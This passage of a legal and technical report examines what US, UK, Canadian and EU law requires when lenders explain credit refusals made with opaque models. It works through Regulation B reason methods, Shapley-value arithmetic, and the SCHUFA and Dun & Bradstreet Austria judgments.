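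The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's approach is closer to the OCC's latest one. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, sets out principles for banks that have permission to use internal models. A bank has to rank its models by risk, and when it assesses the complexity of models that use newer technologies, it may consider how interpretable and explainable they are. A model that is hard to explain then gets closer scrutiny. The statement is not a rule, but UK supervisors expect banks to meet it, while US supervisors do not currently say the same about SR 26-2.

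Canada's banking supervisor finalised Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and the guideline takes effect in May 2027. It covers insurers as well as banks, and expressly includes AI and machine learning among the models they must manage. US banks do not yet know whether their supervisors will set explicit expectations for generative systems.

The frankest discussion of particular methods is in the BIS paper on managing explanations, produced in 2025 by the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, which does not supervise banks. The paper warns that SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations can be inaccurate or unstable and may not generalise from one case to others, and that there is no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is good. It says that supervisors might accept a less explainable model that performs better, provided that the bank has adequate safeguards, and that for capital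 calculations they could limit such models to certain kinds of exposure or set a floor for the resulting capital requirement. Such a floor limits the harm from a wrong model even when nobody has explained the model.

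## What US credit law accepts as reasons for a refusal

In the United States, a refused applicant's right to an explanation comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending, and not from guidance on model risk. The act entitles an applicant to a statement of specific reasons when a lender takes "adverse action". This usually means refusing a loan, but it also covers closing an account, worsening its terms or declining to raise a credit limit. The CFPB's Regulation B sets out the detailed rules, which apply to every creditor, including those that use opaque models.

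Congress added the duty to explain refusals in 1976. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), a policy statement on opaque models, cites two appeals court rulings on its purpose. Lenders who know they must explain refusals have less room to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can improve their finances or correct a mistake in their records. A wrong surrogate explanation, even a plausible one, can hide a discriminatory factor or lead applicants to fix something that made no difference to the decision.

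### What a notice must contain

A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to send an adverse action notice. According to the CFPB's examination manual chapter *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), the lender can either state its reasons in the notice or tell applicants how to request them within the next 60 days. Businesses with revenues above $1 million get written reasons only if they ask in writing.

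The reasons must be specific, and they must be the principal ones. Regulation B expressly rules out telling applicants only that they did not meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score, both of which are true of nearly everyone a model refuses. The regulation sets no number of reasons, but the CFPB's commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help applicants. In practice, a lender whose model has 200 inputs has to rank them for each refused applicant and report the top few. Feature attribution methods such as SHAP produce this kind of ranking, which explains much of their appeal to lenders.

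The notice can still be very brief. A lender must name factors it actually scored, but it need not explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant. In the commentary's example, the lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. It must name a principal factor even when the connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car.

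A surrogate has less to get right here, because the lender keeps only the names of a few factors and discards the size and sign of each contribution. A calculation that overstated every contribution by half could still lead to a correct notice. But such short reasons can be unclear to applicants. "Number of accounts" could mean too many or too few, and in an opaque model which one applies could depend on the rest of the applicant's file.

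The lender also has to know which part of its process led to the refusal. If an opaque model passes an application and a loan officer then refuses it, the commentary requires the reasons to come from the officer's review, even if the model considered the same facts. If a past bankruptcy triggers automatic refusal, the lender must disclose the bankruptcy. In both cases, the lender could not take its reasons from a surrogate fitted to the model's scores, however high its fidelity, because the score did not decide the outcome. If an application falls into a grey band between approval and refusal and an officer then refuses it, the notice must give reasons from both the scoring and the officer's review.

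### Key factors and principal reasons

A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), governs the use of credit reports. A lender that refuses someone partly because of a credit report, and that used a credit score, must disclose the score and the "key factors" that lowered it. Circular 2023-03 in the Federal Register (2024) quotes the statute's definition of key factors as all the relevant elements or reasons that hurt the person's score, listed in order of their effect. The list is normally limited to four, with a fifth allowed if the number of recent inquiries is a key factor. FCRA's notice duties also apply to employers, landlords and insurers who use such reports.

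The key factors required by FCRA explain a credit score, while the principal reasons required by ECOA explain the lender's decision. Suppose a credit bureau gives an applicant a score of 640, with high card balances and a missed payment as the key factors. The lender feeds this score into its own model along with income and the size of the loan, and refuses mainly because the loan is too large for the income. The notice must then include the bureau's key factors to comply with FCRA and, separately, the lender's own reason to comply with ECOA, so copying the bureau's list is not enough.

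FCRA's definition ranks factors by their effect on the score, but it doesn't specify which other score to compare against to measure that effect. The commentary on Regulation B gives two options for this comparison when identifying principal reasons.

### Two lawful answers for one applicant

In both methods that the CFPB approves in the commentary, the lender compares the points an applicant earned on each factor with the average earned by a group of applicants, and reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. The group is either applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, or all applicants.

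A scorecard might use three factors: utilisation (the share of available credit the applicant has already borrowed), account age, and inquiries (recent requests by lenders to see the applicant's credit file). Applicants earn more points for a better record on each factor, and the lender adds the points up.

| | Utilisation | Account age | Inquiries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 20 | 35 | 10 | 65 |
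| Average of applicants who just passed | 40 | 38 | 25 | 103 |
| Shortfall against them | 20 | 3 | 15 | 38 |
| Average of all applicants | 42 | 65 | 28 | 135 |
| Shortfall against them | 22 | 30 | 18 | 70 |

The two main reasons for refusing the applicant are utilisation and inquiries if the lender compares the applicant with those who narrowly passed, but account age and utilisation if it compares the applicant with everyone who applied. A notice listing either pair of reasons is lawful, even though the applicant and the scorecard are the same.

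The choice matters to the applicant. If the pass mark is 100, someone who received the first notice and brought utilisation and inquiries to the just-passing averages would gain 35 points and reach exactly 100. The second notice omits inquiries and leads with account age, which an applicant can do little about except wait. The first method looks more useful here because its comparison group sits close to the pass mark. The second better shows how the applicant differs from the lender's usual customers, most of whom pass comfortably in this example.

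Account age is the largest reason under one approved method and a trivial one under the other, so a reason can only be "principal" relative to a comparison group. The commentary's ban on leaving out a principal reason, however, seems to rest on the assumption that each refusal has one correct set of principal reasons. A lender could avoid the problem by disclosing every factor if it used three, but not if it used thirty.

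#### The link to Shapley values

For a scorecard like this one, the approved methods produce Shapley values with the sign reversed. Write $s_j$ for the applicant's points on factor $j$, and $\bar{s}_j$ for the average points in the reference population. The shortfall is $d_j=\bar{s}_j-s_j$. To calculate Shapley values, give the applicant's own points to the factors in a set $S$, and the group's average points to all the others:

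$$v(S)=\sum_{j\in S}s_j+\sum_{j\notin S}\bar{s}_j$$

Adding factor $i$ to the set replaces its average with the applicant's own points, so the total changes by

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=s_i-\bar{s}_i=-d_i$$

The change is the same whichever factors were already in the set. A Shapley value is a weighted average of such changes, with weights that add up to one, so it equals $-d_i$. In the example, with the just-passing group as the reference population, the Shapley values are −20, −3 and −15, which add up to the gap of −38. With all applicants as the reference population, they are −22, −30 and −18, which add up to −70.

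(This calculation fills in an unknown factor with the average for the whole group. Some versions of SHAP use the average among people who resemble the applicant on the known factors, and then correlated inputs can change the result.)

A lender that applies SHAP to an additive scorecard, with one of the two approved groups as the reference population, therefore gets the same reasons as it would from the commentary's own arithmetic. This is probably the best legal argument for SHAP in US lending, but it applies only to additive models and only with an approved reference population.

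Lenders can easily end up with the wrong reference population. The model's training data is a convenient source of reference cases, but Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that it usually covers only loans the lender granted. A reference population drawn from it may therefore contain mostly approved borrowers, and so represent neither all applicants nor applicants who just passed. The Shapley values would still add up exactly to the gap in scores, so checking the total would not reveal the mistake.

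#### How much choice the lender has

The commentary leaves several decisions to the lender. It does not define how far above the pass mark counts as "slightly above". It also lets lenders calculate the averages either while developing the system or while using it, so a lender could compare this year's applicants with those of several years ago.

Sudjianto and Burakov show how much the first of these decisions can matter. In their simulated credit data, one refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available credit. When they compared this applicant with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed, delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores. They then compared the applicant only with narrow passers who had more similar delinquency histories. Those people used 27% of their credit on average, and the applicant's use of credit became the leading factor.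 The leading reason can therefore change even when the comparison is always with people who just passed, though one simulated case cannot establish how often this happens to real applicants. The narrower group is only part of the group named in the commentary, so a lender using it would probably have to argue that its results are "substantially similar".

Some lenders may be using neither approved comparison. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, write that lenders commonly compare refused applicants with a hypothetical one whose values on every factor are at or near the maximum. The team, which included Sudjianto, worked on model risk at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, so they were in a position to know. They suggest that a percentile such as the median would be more reasonable. If the maximum points in the example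 above were 50, 80 and 45, the applicant would fall short of them by 30, 45 and 35. The leading reasons would then be account age and inquiries, a pair that neither approved method produces.

### When the factors do not add up

The commentary assumes that an applicant has a score on each factor. This is true of a scorecard, but not of an ensemble of trees or a neural network, where the effect of one factor depends on the others. Nair and colleagues show that even very simple models have this problem. If a formula multiplies utilisation by missed payments, the product depends on both factors, and someone has to decide how to divide it between them.

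Their solution compares the refused applicant, *D*, with an accepted reference applicant, *A*. With two factors, the contribution of the first is

$$E_1=\tfrac12\Bigl[f(x_1^D,x_2^D)-f(x_1^A,x_2^D)\Bigr]+\tfrac12\Bigl[f(x_1^D,x_2^A)-f(x_1^A,x_2^A)\Bigr]$$

The analyst switches the first factor from *A*'s value to *D*'s twice, once with the second factor at *D*'s value and once with it at *A*'s, and averages the two changes in the model's output *f*. With more factors, this becomes a version of the Shapley calculation called Baseline Shapley. It needs only the opaque model's outputs for combinations of the two records' values, so the lender doesn't have to fit a surrogate and check its fidelity.

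Nair and colleagues are less hopeful about LIME for this purpose. LIME fits a straight line to the model around the refused applicant, but an accepted applicant may be far away, where the line may describe the model badly.

Still, averaging is only one convention. Suppose a model deducts 80 points from anyone who has both high utilisation and a recent missed payment, but nothing for either one alone. It also deducts 50 points for many recent inquiries. The refused applicant has all three problems, and the reference applicant has none. An analyst could measure each factor's contribution in at least three ways.

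| Method | Utilisation | Missed payment | Inquiries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start from the refused applicant and repair one factor at a time | 80 | 80 | 50 | 210 |
| Start from the reference applicant and worsen one factor at a time | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Shapley values, with the sign reversed | 40 | 40 | 50 | 130 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the real gap of 130 points, but they rank inquiries first even though the applicant would gain more by fixing either of the other two problems. Worsening one factor at a time gives the least defensible result, since it leaves out two factors that together lower the applicant's score by 80 points. The choice between the other two methods depends on what the notice is for. The first row would be more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to fix.

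#### What "substantially similar" could mean

On an additive scorecard, all three methods would give identical results, and with the right comparison group these would match the results of an approved method. The commentary's approval of methods with "substantially similar" results could mean that a method qualifies if it matches an approved one on models where the approved one works. This is a sensible minimum, but all three methods in the table meet it and still disagree about the refused applicant, so it doesn't help lenders choose between methods on the models where they need a test.

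Alternatively, a lender could fit an additive surrogate to the opaque model, apply an approved method to the surrogate's points, and compare the results with those of its preferred method. This would give "similar" a definite meaning. But the points would come from the surrogate, and the commentary requires reasons that relate to the factors scored in the lender's system. In the example, an additive surrogate would have to spread the 80-point deduction over everyone with high utilisation or a missed payment, including people to whom the lender's system did not apply it. Agreement with that surrogate would not be good evidence that the reasons are right.

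The phrase might also require only the same kind of comparison. Any reasonable method would then qualify if it compared an applicant with those who just passed or with all applicants. This reading would at least exclude comparisons with a perfect record, but it fits the wording less well because the commentary refers to similar *results*.

The commentary does not define the phrase, so a careful lender has to plan for all these readings. It could run several methods for each refused applicant. There is little to dispute if the methods agree on the leading reasons, and if they don't, the lender can often list the disputed factors, since it can give up to four reasons without exceeding the number the commentary describes as helpful. In the example, combining the results of the first and third methods would put all three factors on the notice.

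Sudjianto and Burakov also separate a factor's contribution to the score from the evidence it adds about default once the lender knows the rest of the file. In their illustration, the rest of the file implies a 10% risk of default, and the applicant's card debts raise it to 20%, which multiplies the odds of default by 2.25. If missed payments already indicate the same financial trouble, the debts could add very little evidence and still take many points off the score. Only the points matter for an adverse action notice. Even if the model weighs factors badly, the lender must report the reasons it actually used, because a notice that gave more sensible ones would be inaccurate.

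### The CFPB's position from 2020 to 2023

In a July 2020 blog post, *Innovation spotlight*, the CFPB acknowledged that its two approved methods, which dated from 1982, might not suit machine learning and that lenders might be unsure how to apply them. It described the existing rules as having "built-in flexibility", because lenders did not have to explain how or why a factor counted and could give reasons that were not on the official sample forms. The CFPB wanted to explore which methods lenders should use to select the reasons, how accurate explanation methods were for deep learning and complex ensembles, and how to word the reasons so that consumers could understand them. It invited lenders to join trial programmes, some of which offered legal protection, and wrote that the results might support an amendment to the regulation or the commentary.

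The commentary still contains only the two methods. The CFPB was much less encouraging in Circular 2022-03, published on 26 May 2022. It told enforcers that ECOA does not permit lenders to use complex algorithms if this means they cannot give specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. The CFPB later added a note to the 2020 post calling it an incomplete description of the law.

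The circular discusses surrogate explanations only in an endnote, where the CFPB accepts them conditionally. The endnote says that some lenders rely on post-hoc explanation methods and that such explanations "approximate models". Lenders must still be able to validate the accuracy of these approximations, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. The CFPB did not name SHAP, LIME or any other method, and it did not specify a measure of accuracy or a minimum level.

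It also left unclear what kind of accuracy it meant. The "accuracy of those approximations" seems to mean fidelity, but lenders must name the factors that actually counted, which requires faithfulness. A lender could report a fidelity of 98% without having validated that the factors it names are the ones that counted.

#### Circular 2023-03 and the sample forms

Such a mistake could reach the applicant through the sample notices that Regulation B provides for lenders to copy. According to the National Law Review, the sample checklist has 23 reasons for refusal and a space for others. In its next circular (2023-03, September 2023), as printed in the Federal Register, the CFPB warned that lenders may not tick the nearest reason if it is not the real one.

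In the CFPB's main example, an algorithm refuses an applicant because of their profession. A notice that gave the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably be unlawful, even if the lender believed the profession mattered because of its effect on future income. In another example, a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop or what they buy. Giving "purchasing history" as the reason would probably be too vague, and the lender would have to give details such as the type of shop. The CFPB had in mind a 2008 case in which the Federal Trade Commission accused the card company CompuCredit of reducing credit limits partly because customers used places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

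In cases like these, a simple surrogate can give the wrong reason for a refusal. Suppose a lender fits a surrogate using only factors that correspond to items on the sample checklist, such as income, debts and length of employment. If the opaque model uses profession, the surrogate can imitate much of its effect through income, because the two are correlated. The surrogate's fidelity may be high, but the notice will list income as the reason when the model used profession. Rudin objected to ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS on the same grounds.

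The law also covers how detailed a reason must be. A model might have forty inputs that describe a customer's purchases, and a lender might add up their contributions and report them under one heading. This can bring purchases into the top four reasons when each input's contribution is too small to rank there alone. But if the lender reports only the heading, the applicant could get the kind of vague reason that the CFPB objected to.

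### The dispute over a usable standard

In May 2022, the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a law firm's blog, called the message of the CFPB's first circular "hardly novel", since Regulation B had never exempted machine learning. It argued that the regulation's commentary gave lenders a method for logistic regression but nothing suitable for machine learning. The CFPB had recognised this uncertainty in 2020. A few months later it hosted an event where participants presented methods for deriving reasons from machine learning models, but a year and a half after that it had not endorsed any of them.

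A spokeswoman for the Credit Union National Association, quoted in CU Times' *CFPB Issues Warning to Lenders Using AI for Credit Decisioning* (2022), said the circular contained no new interpretation of Regulation B. She expected it to have little effect because few credit unions relied exclusively on such algorithms. The law firm Skadden (2024) wrote that some of the second circular followed the regulation closely, while other parts signalled higher expectations of lenders that use AI.

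The complaint is largely right about method. A lender that wanted to validate its SHAP values in 2022 would have learned from the endnote only that it bore the burden of showing that its reasons were accurate. The endnote did not specify which reference population to use, what to compare the results with, or how many wrong notices the CFPB would tolerate.

But this complaint leaves out how much the circulars settled. Lenders could no longer plausibly argue that complexity excused vague reasons or that the sample form protected them. The CFPB also had a defensible reason not to name a method. The commentary lets lenders use various methods, and endorsing SHAP might have encouraged them to treat its output as correct whatever comparison group they used. The CFPB could instead have approved a test. For example, it could have asked lenders to try their method on a model whose true reasons they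 already knew, such as an additive scorecard, and to report how often the leading reasons changed when they changed the comparison group. That would have left lenders free to choose a method and given examiners something to check.

The circulars were also not binding. The CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* describes them as general statements of policy that advise the agencies enforcing consumer law and impose no legal requirements on anyone outside the CFPB. A lender that ignored the endnote and never validated its explanations did not break the law by that alone, but it risked breaking the law because its notices might be wrong.

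### The withdrawal of May 2025

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars among them. The withdrawal may not be permanent. As the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes, the CFPB was still reviewing its guidance to decide what to keep. (The office speaks for small businesses within the US government.)

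According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), the CFPB withdrew its guidance because it now wanted to issue guidance only where it would reduce the burden of compliance, and because it was cutting back its own enforcement. These reasons had little to do with credit models, and the CFPB did not criticise the reasoning in any particular document. NCLC advises lawyers who represent consumers to go on using that reasoning, since courts decide for themselves whether an interpretation of a statute is persuasive. NCLC has an obvious interest in this view, but it is clearly right that the withdrawal left ECOA, Regulation B and the official commentary unchanged. The CFPB adopted the regulation and commentary after public consultation and cannot drop them with a notice.

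A separate rule ended disparate-impact liability under Regulation B in July 2026, but *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists no change to the rules on notices. Lenders must still name the factors they actually scored, and the two methods from 1982 are still approved. However, the CFPB's only explicit statement in these documents that lenders must validate surrogate explanations is gone.

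The CFPB no longer tells lenders to validate their explanation software, but a lender that sends inaccurate reasons still violates the regulation. According to the CFPB's manual, applicants can sue for their actual losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000 each, with a separate limit for class actions. The regulation excuses "inadvertent errors" in notices, such as mechanical or clerical ones, if the lender had procedures reasonably designed to avoid them and corrects them promptly. A lender that had never tested its explanation software would find it hard to show that it had such procedures, so validation remains prudent.

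#### The 2026 examination manual

The manual, which the CFPB updated in July 2026, tells examiners how to check a lender's compliance with ECOA. It follows the regulation closely on reasons for refusal. Examiners check whether notices to consumers give specific and principal reasons, or explain how to get them, and whether lenders have improperly relied on internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score. They review policies, training materials, audits and a sample of loan files, and interview loan officers.

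The manual contains nothing about how a lender should select reasons from an opaque model, which comparison group it should use or how it should validate an explanation. Examiners do collect information about lenders' statistical models, but for the part of the examination that covers how lenders evaluate applications, which is separate from the part on notices. An examiner who followed only the checklist could confirm that a notice gave account age as a specific reason without learning whether the model had given it any weight. (Examiners can go beyond the checklist, and their findings at particular lenders are separate evidence.)

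The record-keeping rules have a similar gap. For consumer loans, a lender must generally keep for 25 months the application, the information used to evaluate it, the notice and the statement of reasons. The manual's list does not mention the comparison group's averages or the settings of any explanation software. A lender could keep everything on the list and still be unable to reproduce, a year later, the calculation that ranked account age above inquiries.

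## What European courts and statutes require of a credit-score explanation

In the European Union, the main right to an explanation of a credit score comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It lets people ask an organisation which personal data it holds about them and how it uses them. If the organisation makes automated decisions about them, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to provide the same information without being asked.

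The automated decisions in question, described in Article 22 of the GDPR, are based solely on automated processing and have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can also demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

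### When a score counts as a decision

Credit scoring is hard to fit into this scheme because two companies often share the work. An agency calculates the score, and a bank uses it to accept or refuse the customer. The agency can argue that it made no decision, while the bank may know little about how the agency calculated the score. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes a typical dispute. A consumer was refused credit because of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and asked about the logic behind the score. The case reached the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether calculating the score was an automated decision.

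The CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, that it is, provided that a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it enters into, performs or ends a contract. The agency then owes the customer an explanation even if the bank formally has the last word. (Under Regulation B in the US, it is the lender that must give reasons.)

A customer may still struggle to show that the bank drew strongly on the score, since only the bank knows how it decided. German courts have differed in how much they require claimants to show. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), LG Bayreuth, a regional court, presumed that a company that pays for an agency's scores relies on them unless proven otherwise. The Munich appeal court (OLG München) was stricter in *Keine Unterlassungs- und Schadensersatzansprüche wegen automatisierter Bonitätsscoreermittlung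 durch Wirtschaftsauskunftei* (2025), requiring claimants who sought to stop an agency from scoring people to set out and prove their case individually.

The SCHUFA judgment also left open how much an agency must explain, as the law firm Arthur Cox points out in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The CJEU answered that question 14 months later.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

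A mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the court papers call CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her.

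According to the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company gave CK a score and stated that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". An Austrian federal court held in October 2019 that CK could not understand from this how the company had arrived at her score. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, the City of Vienna refused on the ground that the company had already met its obligation, even though it had disclosed nothing more. CK then took the city to court.

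The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed what the company would have to disclose: CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the disclosures. A check was warranted because the information CK received showed her credit standing as very good, yet the actual assessment was that she could not afford €10 a month.

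The CJEU ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to obtain the result. It reasoned that people who do not understand why a decision went against them cannot effectively contest it. The complexity of the process does not excuse a failure to explain it, and the CFPB told US lenders the same in 2022.

The formula on the expert's list would not have been enough by itself, because an explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. The CJEU rejected a detailed description of every step for the same reason. The company has to describe the procedure so that CK can understand which of her data it used.

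The CJEU then came close to endorsing counterfactual explanations. It wrote that, for this kind of profiling, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. But it left that finding to the Vienna court, and the company still had to tell CK which data it had used. If the company told her only that she would have passed with a different address, she would not know whether her age had counted.

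### Whether a surrogate would be enough

The CJEU did not discuss surrogate explanations, and lawyers could draw opposite conclusions from its wording.

On a strict reading, the words "actually applied" exclude surrogates. A surrogate is a different procedure that usually reaches similar results, and the customer has a right to an explanation of the one that produced the score. The facts of the case support this reading. An equally weighted sum is about as simple as a surrogate can be, and its result for CK, the customer who had asked, differed from that of the actual profiling. High average fidelity across other customers would not have helped CK. The CJEU told Dun & Bradstreet that, if the two results differed, it had to explain the difference and how it had obtained the actual result.

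On a more generous reading, a surrogate can be a legitimate simplification. The CJEU ruled out exhaustive descriptions, so any acceptable explanation of an opaque model must omit most of it. The court was also willing to consider counterfactual explanations, which, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, "need not reflect internals". If such an explanation can be lawful, it seems odd to reject a surrogate merely because its internals differ from the model's.

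The generous reading is more convincing, but only for statements that are true of the opaque model itself. Nothing in the judgment allows an explanation to be wrong, even though it may omit a great deal. The agency could use a surrogate to find statements worth making, then check each one against the model.

Suppose a customer earns €24,000 and scores 520, and the lender requires 550. According to a local surrogate, each extra €1,000 of income adds 3 points, so the agency plans to tell the customer that an income of €34,000 would have been enough. But the opaque model adds no points for income above €30,000, so at €34,000 the customer would score only 538 and the lender would still refuse. The surrogate may be faithful near €24,000 and still lead to a false explanation, which the agency could discover by running the model once more with the higher income.

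SHAP values can lead to a similar mistake. In the earlier example, where two factors share an 80-point deduction, each factor gets a SHAP value of 40 points, but fixing either one would recover all 80. An agency that presented the SHAP values as the points an applicant could gain would therefore understate the gain by half. The values could still help the agency decide which factors to mention.

An explanation can be incomplete even if rerunning the model confirms every statement in it. A surrogate tree might use six of the model's 200 inputs, and a customer who saw only the tree would not learn that the other 194 included their address. The agency should therefore base its account of the data it used on the model's own inputs, grouped so that a customer can understand them.

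A global surrogate also may not explain an individual result, because it describes the model's behaviour over a whole population. Górski (2026) observes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that income could carry half the weight in a model overall while credit history decided one particular case. The paper reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal and Austria's Federal Administrative Court had been satisfied with aggregate weights, which give each factor's importance across all cases. The CJEU's adviser in the SCHUFA case had wanted the reasons for the individual result as well. Aggregate weights alone are hard to defend after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because the CJEU described a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and its result.

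Górski would go further and have lenders justify their decisions in legal and social terms, much as a judge who relies on an expert must still give reasons for the judgment. Customers would probably find this more useful than a list of weights. However, a lender using an opaque model could give reasons that played no part in the decision, as people can for their own decisions. Under the CJEU's test, such a justification could accompany an explanation of what the model did but could not replace it.

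### Trade secrets

Austrian law excluded access to personal data, as a rule, where it would compromise a company's trade secrets. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule, because the interests have to be weighed in each case. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides whether the customer may see all of it or only part. Under the GDPR, access should not harm trade secrets, but protecting them should not lead a company to refuse all information.

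A customer who receives a short surrogate explanation cannot tell whether it matches a secret model, and the CJEU did not grant CK everything on the expert's list. But an authority with access to the model could run the customer's case, change the income and check whether the explanation holds. The CJEU asked authorities and courts to weigh interests and did not ask them to test explanations, although the GDPR already lets data protection authorities obtain all the information they need for their work.

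About five weeks after the judgment, the regional court LG München II dismissed a claim against a scoring company in *Endurteil v. 04.04.2025* (2025). The court found no automated decision under Article 22 and therefore no duty to explain the logic. It added that the company could rely on trade secrecy to protect its algorithm. That addition should carry little weight where there is an automated decision, because the company then has to submit the claimed secret for review rather than simply assert secrecy.

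### Enforcement since the judgment

The largest penalty directly concerning such explanations was a €492,000 fine, which Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, announced in *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). A financial company had used algorithms to refuse credit cards to several customers with good credit standing. When customers asked why, the company sent boilerplate, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000* (2025), by the law firm Clyde & Co, connects the fine to the standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, under which a generic description is not enough.

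The Austrian authority reached a similar conclusion in a decision published by the privacy group noyb (2025). It found that a company had infringed the GDPR by not giving a complainant meaningful and comprehensible information about the logic of its automated decision-making. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that an Austrian authority wanted explanations an average person could understand rather than technical documentation. A lender that sent customers an unedited SHAP chart would probably fail that test, even if the chart was accurate.

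None of these decisions approves or rejects LIME, SHAP or any other method, and no European court or regulator appears to have done so when applying the judgment in 2025 or 2026. The companies in Hamburg and Austria had explained so little that the authorities did not need to ask whether an approximation was good enough.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

*Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) adds a right specifically for people who apply for consumer credit. If a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, Article 18(8) lets the consumer request human intervention, including a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation covers the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance and its effects on the decision.

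The threshold is lower than in the GDPR because the processing only has to be "involved". A lender therefore cannot avoid the duty by having an employee make the final decision, and the consumer does not have to prove that the lender drew strongly on a score. The lender must also give the explanation itself, even if it bought the score from an agency that keeps its model secret. It then needs enough information from the agency to explain the assessment, or it will be tempted to fit its own surrogate to the scores.

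Górski notes that the directive does not define "logic" precisely, but that its wording is close enough to the GDPR's for one to guide the interpretation of the other. If courts agree, the CJEU's requirement to explain the procedure actually applied will probably also apply under the directive.

Because this is a directive, it takes effect through national law. Member states had to adopt their laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. The 2026 postponement of parts of the AI Act did not change those dates. In countries that kept to the timetable, the right had applied for about two weeks by early December 2026, too short a time for any court to have settled what it requires. Mortgages may fall under separate national rules, as they do in Austria, so the GDPR remains important for them.

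### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision based on such a system's output can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

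Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, explain that the European Parliament added Article 86 of the AI Act late in the negotiations to cover decisions that might escape Article 22 of the GDPR because a human took part. The SCHUFA judgment then removed much of the need for it. They argue that Article 86 must still be somewhat broader than Article 22 and covers, in principle, any use of a system that could significantly influence the outcome.

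Commentators disagree about whether Article 86 of the AI Act adds anything for borrowers. It applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive does. Wendehorst and Dorffner include credit assessments among the systems it covers. The words "to the extent" suggest that Article 86 does not apply to consumer credit under the directive but could still apply to a loan outside it, such as a mortgage.

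*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) considers how lenders might meet the AI Act's duties. It warns that SHAP and counterfactual explanations both depend on how a model behaves on unrealistic inputs, and that SHAP can be manipulated. It proposes "explanation cards" to help people interpret these explanations, and derives mathematical guarantees for a card on loan decisions. No authority has approved such cards, but a guarantee about what an explanation means would be more useful to a regulator than the name of the method that produced it.

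#### What the postponement changed

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general start date. A few weeks before that date, the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the act's Chapter III. For credit scoring and other listed uses, these sections now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the regulation did not postpone.

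The practical effect of Article 86 before December 2027 is doubtful. The article covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies listed systems as high-risk is in Section 1, so a lender could argue that no system yet meets the definition. The duty to tell people that an organisation used such a system on them is in Section 3, and without that notice many will not know that they can ask for an explanation.

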